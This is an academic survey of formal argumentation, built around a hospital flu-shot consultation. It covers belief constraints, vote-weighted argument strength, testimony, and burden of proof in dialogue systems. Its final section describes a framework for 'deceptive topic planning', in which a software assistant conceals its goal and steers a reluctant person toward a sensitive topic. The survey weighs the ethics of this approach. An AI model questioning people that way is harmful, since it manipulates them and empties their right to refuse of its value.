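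A builder can judge how far to trust the list of candidate arguments by having the system record how many newly disclosed arguments were already on it. If 18 of the first 20 were, a stable label deserves some confidence, at least for the kinds of reasons that people are willing to disclose. If only five were, the hospital should take "stable" to mean only that no argument on the list would change the result.

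## Recording and weighing opinions given without reasons

A system can use the nurse's answer without first working out her argument. When she ticks "disagree", the system can store her opinion of B as a number without adding anything to the argument graph. It is harder to decide how much that number should count, especially when many people give one.

### Storing one person's beliefs

*Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information* (2014) gives a reason for storing beliefs separately from arguments. An audience may be unwilling or unable to add counterarguments, so a graph of what people have said leaves out part of what they think. For example, the nurse's degree of belief in B is 0.2 whether or not she has given an argument against it.

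A bare list of such numbers does not show how a change in one belief should affect the others. Hunter, Polberg and Thimm (2018), in *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences*, add this information. An epistemic graph consists of arguments joined by arrows, a label on each arrow (support, attack, or a dependency that is neither), and a set of constraints on the degrees of belief. One common constraint, coherence, limits belief in an argument and belief in its attacker to a total of 1. Writing p(x) for the degree of belief in x, the hospital's graph would have three such constraints:

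- p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1
- p(B) + p(C) ≤ 1
- p(C) + p(D) ≤ 1

The nurse believes A to degree 0.6, B to 0.2, C to 0 and D to 1. Her totals are 0.8, 0.2 and 1, so she satisfies all three constraints. The constraints limit how strongly she can believe each argument but set no minimum, so she can disbelieve B for a reason that the graph does not contain. A builder could add a minimum, such as p(B) + p(C) ≥ 1, so that anyone who rejects C, the only stated objection to B, has to believe B. The nurse would break that rule, so a builder who doubts that the graph is complete should leave the rule out.

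Hunter and colleagues had such cases in mind, including a patient who keeps an embarrassing fact from a doctor and a participant who disbelieves an apparently unattacked argument because he privately knows a reason to doubt it. Their constraints need not cover every argument or specify exact degrees of belief. If the only information available is that someone disagrees with B, the system can store p(B) < 0.5.

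A constraint can also stand in for an unstated reason. In one of their examples, Mary and Jane are shopping for a party and cannot afford everything on their list. The system can store a constraint that they reject at least one item, or it can add their small budget to the graph as an argument. The constraint is shorter, but only an argument can be attacked, as it is when Mary finds spare money in her backpack. The nurse's p(B) < 0.5 is like the shopping constraint. If she later discloses X, her argument from the ward's figures, the system should replace the constraint with X and a rule that anyone who believes X disbelieves B. A colleague who then refutes X also removes the limit on the nurse's belief in B.

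### Updating the beliefs after each exchange

A user model is an opponent model that a program keeps of the person it is talking to. After each exchange, the program adds the new information as a constraint and looks for the beliefs that satisfy all the constraints with the least change.

In *Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation*, Potyka, Polberg and Hunter (2019) give an example that fits the readers who agreed with both A and B. Suppose someone believes A to degree 0.6 and B to degree 0.7, then recognises that the two conflict. The total is 1.3, which is 0.3 above the maximum of 1. If the program minimises the sum of the squared changes, each belief falls by 0.15, to 0.45 and 0.55. The program should not make this update for someone who takes A to mean only that staff are not obliged to have the shot, because that person sees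 no conflict.

The program's predictions depend more on the choice of constraints than on the arithmetic. Suppose another participant starts with beliefs of 0.6 in A and C and 0.4 in B and D, then hears the case for D and rates it 0.9. Coherence limits C to at most 0.1 but requires no other change, so the program predicts that she will still rate B at 0.4. With the extra floor under B, it predicts 0.9 for B and 0.1 for A. If she rates B at 0.3, the program should store 0.3. The large error in the prediction made with the floor suggests that she has an undisclosed argument or that the floor was a mistake. Since readers' ratings hardly changed in the flu experiment, the model without the floor is a safer default.

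The result also depends on how the program measures change. Hunter, Polberg and Potyka (2018), in *Updating Belief in Arguments in Epistemic Graphs*, follow a regular train passenger called Terry, whose beliefs change as he travels:

| | Train arrives at 2 pm | It usually runs late | It is moving slowly | App lists it as on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Terry checks the app, and the train is at normal speed | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 |
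| Bad weather slows the train | 0.175 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.5 |

The values for belief in a 2 pm arrival are sensible, but the last column is odd. Terry has just seen the app list the train as on time, yet his belief that the app lists it as on time falls from 1 to 0.5 when the train slows down. Hunter and colleagues interpret this as doubt about whether the listing means that the train will arrive on time, but none of their constraints requires the fall. It happens because the program measures change over every possible combination of arguments. Terry had given no probability to any combination with a slow train, so the program has no earlier values to preserve there and divides his belief about the app equally.

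To avoid such side effects, Potyka and colleagues first minimise the changes in the degrees of belief, then use the combinations only to choose between equally good results. Terry's belief about the app would then stay at 1. Their method also needs much less computation. In a dialogue about study fees with 13 arguments, a full probability distribution needs 8,192 numbers, but the updated degrees of belief need only 13. The shorter list cannot record which arguments a person would accept together, but a consultation that collects one rating per argument does not gather that information anyway.

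There is some evidence that user models are useful. In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) found that a persuasion program that modelled people's beliefs and concerns did better than a baseline that modelled neither. Their comparison does not show how much of the gain came from modelling beliefs alone.

A recorded belief may not be enough to decide what to do next. Hunter, Polberg and Thimm describe a program designed to persuade a woman called Rachel to stop smoking. It suggests a yoga class, but she strongly disagrees and ends the conversation. The program can record how much she disagrees, but it has no record that she uses a wheelchair and that the classes did not suit her, so it has no basis for choosing a better suggestion.

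### Forcing the opinion into a labelling

A system could instead turn the nurse's ratings into standard labels, with A and D "in" and B and C "out". This is not a legal labelling of the hospital's graph, because B's only attacker is out. Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation*, describe two operations, due to Caminada and Pigozzi, that together repair such a labelling:

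1. Keep as many of the "in" and "out" labels as the graph can justify, and mark the other arguments undecided. D stays in and C stays out, but A and B become undecided.
2. Add the fewest labels needed to make the labelling complete. Since C is out, B becomes in, and A therefore becomes out.

The first step deletes the nurse's opinion of B, and the second reverses it.

*Equilibrium States in Numerical Argumentation Networks* (Gabbay and Rodrigues, 2014) describes another way to reach a complete labelling. The method starts with a number for each argument and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until they settle, staying as close as possible to the initial values. This is useful when the graph allows more than one complete labelling. If C and D attacked each other, for example, a person's initial values could help decide whether to accept B and D or A and C. The original graph has only one complete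 labelling, so the nurse's 0.2 for B cannot affect the result.

Both methods look for a defensible position, and the nurse's position is not defensible on the stated arguments. A system could show her this, but it should keep her original ratings, since they are the only sign that the graph may be missing something.

### "Undecided", "don't know" and "won't say"

A participant who calls herself undecided about B is describing her own state of mind. In a complete labelling, however, the label "undecided" must be justified by the labels of the argument's attackers, as Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2016) explain in *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)*. B's only attacker in the hospital's graph is out, so a complete labelling cannot label B undecided.

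People who give no clear verdict also have different reasons, and a form that offers only a midpoint mixes them together. The analysis of the flu experiment did the same when it scored "don't know" as a midpoint. A consultation should store these answers separately:

| Answer | What to store | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided: "I see both sides" | A degree of belief of 0.5 | Ask what would tip the balance |
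| Don't know: "I can't judge this" | No degree of belief, and a code for missing knowledge | Offer information, then ask again |
| Won't say: "I'd rather not answer" | No degree of belief, and a code for refusal | Do not keep asking |
| No answer | No degree of belief, and a code for a blank | Check that she saw the question |

The way a system codes refusals affects the average. Suppose that four of ten employees disagree with B, which puts each of them at 1/6, and the other six refuse to answer. The average among those who answered is 0.17. If the system records each refusal as 0.5, the average rises to 0.37, although nobody has said anything in favour of B. The true average could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67, depending on what the six think. A report should give the 0.17 together with the number of refusals. Whether a refusal is itself evidence depends on why people refuse, so designers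 should not choose a code that settles the question in advance.

### Counting votes as part of an argument's strength

With many participants, votes can feed directly into the evaluation of the graph. Leite and Martins, in *Social Abstract Argumentation*, introduced a framework with three parts: a set of arguments, the attacks between them, and the number of votes for and against each argument. The best-known way to evaluate it is the product rule. First, work out each argument's vote share:

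share(x) = votes for x / (votes for x + votes against x + ε),

where ε is a small positive smoothing constant. Then reduce the share according to the strength of the attackers:

strength(x) = share(x) × the product of (1 − strength(y)) over all attackers y of x.

An argument without attackers keeps its full vote share. Suppose ten people vote on each argument in the hospital dispute. Ignoring ε, the results are:

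| Argument | Votes for and against | Vote share | Reduction for the attacker | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8:2 | 0.8 | none | 0.8 |
| C | 2:8 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.04 |
| B | 6:4 | 0.6 | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 | 0.576 |
| A | 5:5 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.576 = 0.424 | 0.212 |

Now ten more people vote against B without giving reasons. B's vote share falls to 6/20, or 0.3, and its strength falls to 0.288. A's strength rises from 0.212 to 0.356, although nobody has changed their vote on A or said anything in its favour.

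In *Social Argumentation Systems*, Bikakis, Flouris and colleagues (2025) describe online debates in which some people write arguments and others only read and vote. They hold that every vote should have an effect, that no argument should win on authority, and that an argument should never be stronger than its vote share. They also think that labels with only two or three possible values risk badly under-representing the voters.

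A later version also lets people vote on attacks, so readers who did not see D as a reason against C can say so. If half the voters accept that attack and everyone accepts the others, D's effective strength against C is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. C's strength then rises from 0.04 to 0.12, and B's falls slightly, from 0.576 to 0.528.

The rule handles new arguments less well. An argument without votes has strength 0, so if the nurse disclosed X and nobody voted on it, B would be unaffected. With ε = 0.1, a single vote for X would raise its strength from 0 to 0.91, above D's 0.79 with eight votes for and two against. Yet Bikakis and colleagues want small changes in the votes to produce small changes in the result. A larger ε would make this jump smaller, but it would also lower the vote shares of all the other arguments.

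Leite and Martins conjectured that the product rule always gives exactly one set of strengths. *A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017) proves this for up to three arguments and gives a counterexample with four. The four arguments form a square in which neighbours attack each other, and each has one vote in favour. One solution gives all four the same strength. Another gives two opposite corners a strength of 0.889 and the other two 0.011, and a third swaps these values. The hospital's graph has no such loops, so its strengths are unique. A builder whose graph has loops should check for further solutions before publishing a ranking.

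### Counting the same reason twice

Suppose the ten people who voted against B all had X in mind, and one of them now discloses it. X attacks B and, after a vote, has a strength of 0.7. If the ten votes against B stay in place, B's strength is 0.3 × 0.96 × 0.3 = 0.086, and A's is 0.457. If the voters withdraw them, B's strength is 0.6 × 0.96 × 0.3 = 0.173, and A's is 0.414.

The lower figure for A is correct if X was the voters' only reason. Their votes stood in for an argument that the graph did not yet contain. Now that the graph contains X, keeping the votes counts the same reason against B twice.

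Some of the ten may have had other reasons, however, so the system should ask each of them whether X was why they voted against B before it deletes any votes. If six say yes and withdraw their votes, the remaining count is 6:8, and A's strength is 0.438. This only works if the system can match votes to voters, which an anonymous consultation may not allow. If it cannot, it could report A's strength as a range from 0.414 to 0.457.

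Double counting can also happen without any undisclosed argument. Five people voted against A, perhaps because they found B convincing. In that case B has already lowered A's vote share to 0.5, and the product rule lowers it again for B's attack. If the system removed those five votes, A's strength would be 0.424, twice the original 0.212. A better form would ask people to judge each argument without considering the objections already listed. Many people will find this difficult, so the system should also let them mark a listed argument as the reason for their vote.

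### Keeping the votes out of the graph

Votes can also decide which attacks succeed. Rossie and colleagues examine a method that deletes an attack if the attacking argument has a lower vote share than its target. On the original votes, the method deletes C's attack on B, and the system accepts B and D. After the ten unexplained votes, B's share is 0.3 and A's is 0.5, so the method also deletes B's attack on A. The system then accepts A, B and D, so its conclusions are both that staff should have the shot and that they do not need it.

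Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, leave the graph alone. They first find its preferred extensions, which are its largest defensible sets of arguments. Each voter approves any arguments she likes, and the votes only determine which of these positions to present. A position represents a voter to the extent that it contains what she approved:

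representation = number of her approved arguments in the position / number of arguments she approved.

If the system presents several positions, only the one that represents a voter best counts towards her representation. Different voting rules then choose the set of positions that maximizes total representation, the representation of the worst-represented voter, or the number of fully represented voters.

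Under this method, a ballot can help to choose a defensible position even if it is not one itself. Bernreiter and colleagues use the example of a Canadian discussion of electoral reform. The most common ballot, cast by 33 people, approved a single argument that could not defend itself. Seven others approved a set containing arguments that attack each other.

The hospital's graph has only one preferred extension, {B, D}, so the nurse, who approves A and D, can be represented only to degree 1/2. Suppose someone adds X, and B and X attack each other. The graph then has two preferred extensions, {B, D} and {A, D, X}. If six people approve B and D and four approve A and D, the first position has a total representation of 6 + 4 × 1/2 = 8, and the second has 6 × 1/2 + 4 = 7. A hospital that can publish only one position would choose {B, D}. If it can publish both, everyone is fully represented,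 including the four who never mentioned X.

Bernreiter and colleagues assume that each voter, given enough time, would arrive at a defensible position in the graph. This assumption can fail when an argument is undisclosed, because the nurse's considered position may contain an argument that is missing from the graph. Core representation, one of their measures, can fail to reveal this problem. It compares how many of a voter's approved arguments a position contains with the most that any available position contains. In the original graph, no position contains more than one of the nurse's two approved arguments, so {B, D}, which contains one, gets a perfect score of 1 for her, even though she rejects B.

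Approval ballots cannot show that a voter rejects an argument. Suppose two people approve only D, but one has no view on the other arguments while the other person opposes B. Both ballots are {D}, so the position {B, D} counts as representing both voters fully, even though one of them opposes B. Rossie and colleagues therefore let people vote for an argument, vote against it or abstain. One of their measures, utility, counts the votes that agree with a position and subtracts those that conflict with it. It gives {B, D} a score of 1 for the first person and 0 for the second. Their framework can therefore record rejections more accurately, but it assumes that the graph is complete, so it does not treat a rejection as a sign that an argument is missing.

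Judgment aggregation asks more of each person, who has to submit a whole labelling. The aim is to combine these into one labelling for the group. Awad and colleagues use the example of four jurors in a murder case. Evidence puts the suspect at the scene, while a witness saw someone who looked like him in a bar at the same time. The jurors can legitimately accept either piece of evidence or remain undecided. Combining legal labellings does not always produce another legal labelling, so the method has to do more than count votes. Caminada and Pigozzi proposed three operators:

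- The sceptical operator keeps only labels that everyone gives, and then drops any that the graph cannot justify.
- The credulous operator keeps a label if at least one person gives it and nobody gives the opposite one, and then makes the same check.
- The super-credulous operator takes the credulous result and adds whatever labels follow from it.

These operators are meant for groups such as juries, whose members share responsibility for the decision, and their results never contradict anyone who submitted a legal labelling. The nurse's labelling is not legal, so strictly she could not take part. Suppose the hospital admits it anyway, alongside those of nine people who accept B and D and reject A and C. The sceptical and credulous operators both leave A and B undecided, so one unexplained opinion blocks the other nine. Because C is out, the super-credulous operator then labels B in and A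 out, which overrules her completely.

For a staff consultation, selecting representative positions is more useful than either result, as long as the system also shows how many people rejected each published argument.

### An opinion as testimony

So far, a vote has counted the same whoever cast it. But the nurse has worked on the ward for years, and her opinion may be evidence about B in its own right. The philosopher Douglas Walton set out the usual form of an argument from expert opinion: E is an expert in subject S; E asserts that claim P, which belongs to S, is true; so P is presumably true. He added six critical questions, which test whether the presumption holds:

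| Critical question | Applied to the nurse's answer |
|---|---|
| How credible is she as an expert? | She has long experience of the ward but has not studied vaccines |
| Is the claim in her field? | She can say who fell ill, but it is harder for her to tell whether the shot prevented flu |
| What exactly did she assert? | Only that she disagrees with B, which she may have read as a call for compulsory shots |
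| Is she trustworthy? | She may have a stake in the outcome |
| Do other experts agree with her? | The hospital can ask its doctors and other wards |
| Does her view rest on evidence? | Nobody knows, because she left the comment box empty |

A system can add the nurse's opinion to the graph as an argument, T: an experienced nurse thinks that staff should not have the shot, so presumably they should not. T attacks B, and a poor answer to a critical question attacks T. Colleagues can then respond to T without the nurse having to disclose her reason. But while nobody attacks T, the grounded labelling puts B out. If the system created such an argument for every "disagree", any participant could defeat any claim with one click, so it should require some evidence of expertise before adding T.

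Probability offers a more gradual treatment. Suppose the hospital considers it equally likely that B is right or wrong. The nurse has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that she gives the correct verdict 80% of the time whichever is the case. When she says that B is wrong, Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If a second nurse, equally reliable and independent of the first, also says that B is wrong, the probability rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. But if both nurses are merely repeating what they read in the same staff newsletter, the probability stays at 0.8. The hospital may be unable to tell these cases apart, because nurses who give opinions without reasons don't mention the newsletter. If there is an even chance that the second nurse is repeating the first one's source, the probability is 0.86.

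The mistake grows quickly with the number of people. Each independent opinion multiplies the odds that B is wrong by 4, so ten of them would raise the odds from 1:1 to more than a million to one, while ten opinions drawn from one newsletter would raise them only to 4:1. A system that cannot collect people's reasons can still record whether their information came from their own ward, a colleague, or something they read. That may be enough to group opinions with a common source.

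Reliability also depends on how much more often a person rejects false claims than true ones. A nurse who hates needles might have a 90% chance of rejecting B whether it is right or wrong. Her answer would then carry no information about B, however confident she sounded. The hospital can estimate both rates only from earlier judgements whose outcomes it knows.

If the nurse later discloses X, the system should evaluate X and stop counting her opinion as separate evidence, unless she also has other grounds. Otherwise it counts X twice, as the product rule does when the old votes stay in place.

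### Whether unexplained opinions should count

Some people hold that an opinion without a reason should carry no weight in argumentation. Dung's theory supports this view, since it evaluates arguments without using opinions. The view appeals mainly because it is fair to whoever has to answer the objection. Whoever put forward B can reply to X by checking the ward's figures, but cannot reply to ten ticks. Votes are also easy to organise, and counting them removes an incentive to explain. In the worst case, as with the deleted attacks, votes can make a system accept two contradictory claims.

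The opposing view is that ignoring such opinions throws away real evidence. Rossie and colleagues argue that a democratic decision must take account of how far citizens agree, as well as of arguments and attacks. Opinions given without reasons can also reflect unstated knowledge. In the flu experiment, about a quarter of the readers wrote down their missing reasons, and until then their ratings were the only sign of those reasons. A rule that gives weight only to stated reasons favours people who are articulate, have time to write and have nothing private to protect.

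Much of the disagreement comes from using one number to settle several questions. The graph determines whether the stated arguments support B, and ten unexplained votes do not change that. The votes are direct evidence of whether staff accept B, but they are evidence of whether B is true only to the extent that the voters are reliable and independent. A defender of the first view can therefore admit that the votes are evidence and still keep them out of the labels. A defender of the second has to say what the votes are evidence of, which the product rule leaves unclear because it combines popularity with the strength of objections.

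There is good reason to give unexplained opinions no weight when a decision has to be justified to the person it affects. A court, a benefits office or a disciplinary panel should not rule against someone on an objection that nobody has put to that person. A system that checks whether a written case supports its conclusion should also give such opinions no weight. Persuasion programs, forecasts of how many staff will turn up for a vaccination, and rankings of online comments need these opinions, because what people think is part of what they predict or report. In specialist advice, an unexplained judgement deserves weight if the adviser has a record that others can check, and much less if she does not.

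The hospital's consultation has to serve both purposes, so it should report the label and the votes together. The stated arguments support B, but 14 of the 20 people who voted on it were against it, and ten of those 14 gave no reason.

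## Asking for reasons and interpreting a refusal

Ten of the 14 people who voted against B gave no reason. A system can ask them for one. Some will answer, others will find they have none to give, and a few will decline. The rules of the dialogue determine how each response affects the objection, and researchers have proposed very different rules.

### Who has to answer a challenge

The modern study of these rules probably began with the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970. In his "Why-Because System with Questions", a participant who is asked "Why S?" must deny S, say that he has no commitment to it, or back it with another statement. Walton (2014) explains in *Burden of Proof in Dialogue Systems* that Hamblin used the simpler notion of "initiative" instead of a burden of proof. Initiative is roughly the upper hand, and it moves back and forth as the two parties argue.

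Most of the later systems that Prakken (2006) reviews in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* offer a similar choice between giving an argument and retracting the claim, but they differ on who must make that choice. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, separate assertions from concessions, and only assertions carry a duty to give reasons. Someone who merely grants that flu spreads by touch does not have to prove it. A persuasion dialogue can also include people who only doubt a claim and so have nothing to defend.

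The nurse's tick in the "disagree" box could mean that she does not accept B or that she thinks B is wrong. In the first case, whoever put B forward has to convince her. In the second, she has made a claim of her own, and her colleagues can ask her to support it. A single "disagree" box cannot separate the two, so the form should offer both options before the system asks anybody for reasons.

Systems also differ over what counts as an answer. Walton and Krabbe, like J. Mackenzie in a 1979 system, let participants give incomplete arguments but commit the speaker to the missing step. If the nurse says that the shots are useless because half her ward had flu last winter, she is committed to the claim that the flu cases imply the shots are useless, which another participant can then challenge. Researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool required complete arguments, but one of their protocols lets a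 claim serve as its own support. A participant can therefore answer a challenge by repeating the claim, and a ban on repeated moves then ends the dialogue without agreement. Mackenzie prevented such circular answers by forbidding speakers to repeat a claim that the listener has already challenged.

Walton and Krabbe's rules require a participant to reply in each turn to everything in the other's last turn except concessions, so nobody can leave a challenge unanswered. Prakken's framework is less strict. Like the enthymeme system of Xydis and colleagues, it labels the moves themselves and counts a challenge as an attack, so a claim is labelled "out" while a challenge to it is unanswered. The speaker is then losing on that point, but he can turn to something else and come back to it later, or never. Prakken notes that, strictly speaking, a participant's only obligation is to make an allowed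 move when his turn comes.

Challenging a claim takes little effort, so a participant can prolong a dialogue forever by answering each reason with another "why?" Prakken mentions two remedies. The system can specify in advance some shared knowledge that nobody may dispute, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to argue against the claim he keeps questioning.

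### How a strict duty removes a true objection

Suppose the nurse now writes one sentence in the comment box: "This year's shots will not work." Call this N. It is true, because the batch spent a night outside the refrigerator. A friend in the pharmacy told her and begged her not to repeat it. Under a strict duty to answer, the dialogue runs as follows:

1. The nurse claims N, which attacks B. The grounded labelling has D, N and A in and B and C out.
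2. A colleague asks her why the shots will not work.
3. She cannot answer without exposing her friend, so the only move left to her is to retract N.
4. N leaves the graph. B is in again and A is out.

Every objection to B in the hospital's record now has an answer, but the refrigerator is full of spoiled vaccine. Before the challenge, anyone who read the record could see that a nurse expected the shots to fail. The retraction removed the only sign that something was missing.

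Fairness favors the strict rule, since whoever defends B cannot reply to N if no reasons are given for it. This is a reason to stop N from defeating B, but it does not require the system to delete N or to record that the nurse has given it up.

Mackenzie's system attaches consequences to silence even earlier. A claim commits the listener as well as the speaker unless the listener challenges it, on the principle that silence implies consent. That may be reasonable for two people who have sat down to argue, but in a consultation, every employee who skimmed B at the end of a shift without challenging it would count as a supporter of the shots.

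### Four ways to treat a refusal

A system has at least four options when somebody declines to give a reason.

| Rule | Effect on N | Effect on B | Suitable dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is withdrawn | It leaves the record | In | A debate in which both sides can examine the same evidence |
| It stays on record without force | It remains as an open issue but attacks nothing | In, with a note of the open issue | A joint decision, or one that somebody must justify |
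| It keeps some weight as an opinion | It becomes a rating or a piece of testimony | In, alongside a figure for the opposition | A request for advice, or a forecast |
| The refusal counts against the speaker | It becomes less credible than before anyone asked | In, with more confidence | An inquiry into facts that the speaker alone knows and has a duty to disclose |

Walton classifies dialogues by their goals, which explain most of the last column. A persuasion dialogue aims to resolve a difference of opinion by argument. A claim made without a reason fails in that setting even if it is true, so withdrawing it makes sense in a seminar or a program that teaches students to argue.

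Deliberation aims to decide what to do, so a true objection is valuable even if the person who raised it cannot defend it. Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game, which models the stage of a civil lawsuit before trial, is a useful precedent for keeping the claim without giving it force. The parties sort out what they agree on and list the claims still in dispute as issues for the court. The hospital could list N in the same way and have somebody check the refrigerator. This seems the best default for its consultation.

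Keeping N on the list also keeps the record accurate. Prakken distinguishes pure persuasion, in which the outcome depends on what the participants concede or retract, from conflict resolution, in which a third party may decide. A court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end. Similarly, the hospital can go ahead with the shots without recording that the nurse has changed her mind.

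In an information-seeking dialogue, the hospital wants the nurse's judgement because she may know something it does not. In the earlier testimony example, her rejection raised the probability that B is wrong from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose the hospital has found that people who decline to explain themselves are right only 60% of the time. Her refusal to explain then lowers the probability to 0.6, which is still above the initial 0.5.

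The harshest rule for interpreting a refusal fits a vaccine manufacturer that won't hand over its trial results, because nobody else has them and the manufacturer would have reason to publish good ones. The rule fits less well for a nurse who stays silent about a spoiled batch. She arguably ought to report it, at least in confidence, but the system cannot distinguish her silence from that of a colleague with an allergy, who has no duty to disclose it.

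### Placing the burden of proof premise by premise

So far the duty to give reasons has fallen on whoever makes a claim. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, divide it more finely. Carneades is a formal model, and a program of the same name, in which each premise of an argument belongs to one of three types:

- **Ordinary premise:** the person who gives the argument has to support it from the start.
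- **Assumption:** it stands without support until somebody questions it.
- **Exception:** it defeats the argument, but only if the other side supports it.

The model also records whether participants have only stated a premise, questioned it, or decided to accept or reject it. A statement is "acceptable" if the arguments for it meet a chosen standard of proof. The weakest standard requires one argument whose premises all hold, and a stricter one requires an argument that outranks every opposing argument. The table shows when each type of premise holds.

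| Status of the premise | Ordinary premise | Assumption | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | If acceptable | Yes | Unless acceptable |
| Questioned | If acceptable | If acceptable | Unless acceptable |
| Accepted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejected | No | No | Yes |

Gordon and colleagues illustrate the first row with Dutch civil law. A plaintiff who claims to have a contract with the defendant has to bring evidence of an offer and an acceptance, even if the defendant says nothing. Once he has, the defendant's continued silence is enough for the plaintiff's argument to succeed.

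Argument B could have one premise of each type. The ordinary premise is that staff are much exposed to flu, the assumption is that this year's shots work, and the exception is that a particular employee has a medical reason to avoid the shot. B is acceptable once the hospital has shown the exposure. The nurse then questions whether this year's shots work. She doesn't have to give a reason, but after her question the assumption no longer holds by default and needs support. B fails until the hospital provides that support, which it can do by producing the storage log. The log either restores B or reveals the spoiled batch, and nobody has to mention the friend in the pharmacy.

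If the builder had entered "this year's shots do not work" as an exception, the nurse would have had to support it, and the true objection would have failed again. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the builder classifies each premise before the discussion starts. Gordon and colleagues suggest placing the burden on the party with better access to the evidence. For vaccine storage, that is plainly the hospital. But a builder who made every premise an assumption would let one determined person block any proposal by questioning each premise in turn.

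Theorists of argument have disagreed about whether a critical question alone sends the burden back to the arguer or whether the questioner must first bring some evidence. In Carneades, the answer can differ from question to question. Gordon and colleagues treat it as an assumption that an expert's opinion rests on evidence, and as an exception that the expert is unreliable. Anybody can therefore defeat T, the earlier argument from the nurse's expertise, by asking for her evidence if she then refuses to give it, but merely hinting at a hidden motive is not enough. A hospital that wanted to protect unexplained expert judgement could make a lack of evidence an exception as well. Colleagues would then have to show that she has no evidence, which is nearly impossible.

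The burden of proof can also shift partway through an issue. In the murder trial that Gordon and colleagues use as an example, the defence has to produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution then has to persuade the jury that it was not self-defence. One witness says that the victim attacked with a knife, and another says that the accused had time to run away. If the two testimonies are equally strong, self-defence succeeds in a criminal trial but fails in a civil case, where the defendant has the burden of persuasion. A consultation could use the criminal rule. The nurse would have to say very little, perhaps just "check the refrigerator", and the burden of persuasion would then fall on those who want B to stand.

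### Systems that let a participant contribute nothing

Some dialogue systems let participants pass. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) uses one symbol for an agent that has no information to contribute at that point and for one that does not want to contribute any. To simplify its proofs, the paper also assumes that no important argument remains unsaid when the dialogue ends. Passing can do no harm under that assumption, but the assumption excludes the nurse who passes to protect a friend. A consultation needs separate moves for the two cases, just as it needs separate codes for "don't know" and "won't say".

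*Optimization of Information-Seeking Dialogue Strategy for Argumentation-Based Dialogue System* (Katsumi, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that must choose what to ask when most questions get no useful answer. The program tries to build a case that the accused in a murder trial is not guilty, using facts and rules from the play *Twelve Angry Men*. It can ask about 121 facts, but its simulated partner knows only 20 of them and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program learned by trial and error which questions to ask. It built a good enough case in 26.6 of 50 test dialogues on average, compared with 8.4 for the best of three simple strategies. It also needed fewer questions, 7.7 on average against 9.6.

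Tests of stability and relevance can narrow down which questions matter, and Katsumi and colleagues' result suggests that a system can also learn which of them people can probably answer. However, their simulated partner never lies or refuses to answer. When a real employee says "I don't know", they may mean "I'd rather not say", and a program trained on honest partners would stop asking about the topic.

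*Acquiring knowledge from expert agents in a structured argumentation setting* describes an expert who withholds knowledge for harmless reasons, since it may be private or too extensive to send. A client asks the expert whether to buy shares in a company, and the expert sends only the arguments the client needs to reach the same conclusion. If the client has an argument against the advice, it sends that argument to the expert, who can answer it. The paper proves that the client always ends up agreeing with the expert, because the client prefers the expert's view in any conflict. An extension lets the client reject the advice. The hospital would need that extension, since it cannot promise in advance to believe every nurse, but it could use the same exchange of objections. It could send the nurse the best argument for B and ask only whether that argument answers her concern.

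### Approaching an unwilling respondent

All these systems ask their questions openly. Brännström, Dignum and Nieves (2023), in *A Formal Framework for Deceptive Topic Planning in Information-Seeking Dialogues*, consider a person who would refuse a direct question. They took their approach from primary care nurses, who often begin with lighter topics to build trust before raising a sensitive one. In their example, a software assistant tries to find out whether an elderly person is lonely by first asking about the grandchildren.

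The program gives each topic a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how willing the person is to talk about it. The topics form a graph like an argument graph, but with support links as well as attack links. Topic s supports topic t if talking about s makes the person more willing to talk about t, and attacks t if it makes the person less willing. The program may start without these links, so it infers them from what the person says, adding a link between two topics when a remark relates to both.

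Three rules guide the choice of topic. First, the program may open a topic only when the topic's score lies within a set interval. The lower end of the interval protects the person, and the upper end limits how far the program promotes a topic. Second, the score of the hidden goal must not fall from one step to the next. Third, the dialogue ends when the person has provided the information or when the program cannot raise the goal's score above the threshold.

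In the hospital, the program might be trying to learn why the nurse rejects B. Suppose her score is 0.2 for the shot and 0.6 for staffing on the ward, and the lower limit is 0.4. The score for the shot is below the limit, so the program asks about staffing first. She says that last winter was dreadful, with half the team off sick, including several who had had the shot. Her answer concerns both topics, so the program raises her score for the shot to 0.45 and asks about it.

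Brännström and colleagues report no experiment with real people, so their work doesn't show how accurate the scores would be. The rules also allow the person only one move, asserting a belief, so saying "I don't want to talk about that" is not a legal move. At best, the program could treat the remark as a low score and try to raise it another way.

### Whether a system may hide its aim

Brännström and colleagues call their strategy a type of deception and say that it raises ethical questions. It can be defended in part by the example of the nurses who inspired it. They say nothing false, and although the question may be painful if it comes too early, patients usually benefit from it at the right time. A program that waits until someone is ready may be kinder than a form with "Are you lonely?" on its first page.

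The strongest counterargument is that willingness at the end of such a conversation differs from consent at the start. The nurse in the hospital example might never have mentioned her vaccinated colleagues if she had known what the program was meant to find out. By the time it asks about the shot, it already has much of her answer, so her right to refuse has lost most of its value. It also matters who runs the program. A primary care nurse works for the patient's health and is accountable to a profession, whereas the hospital's program works for the employer of the person it questions.

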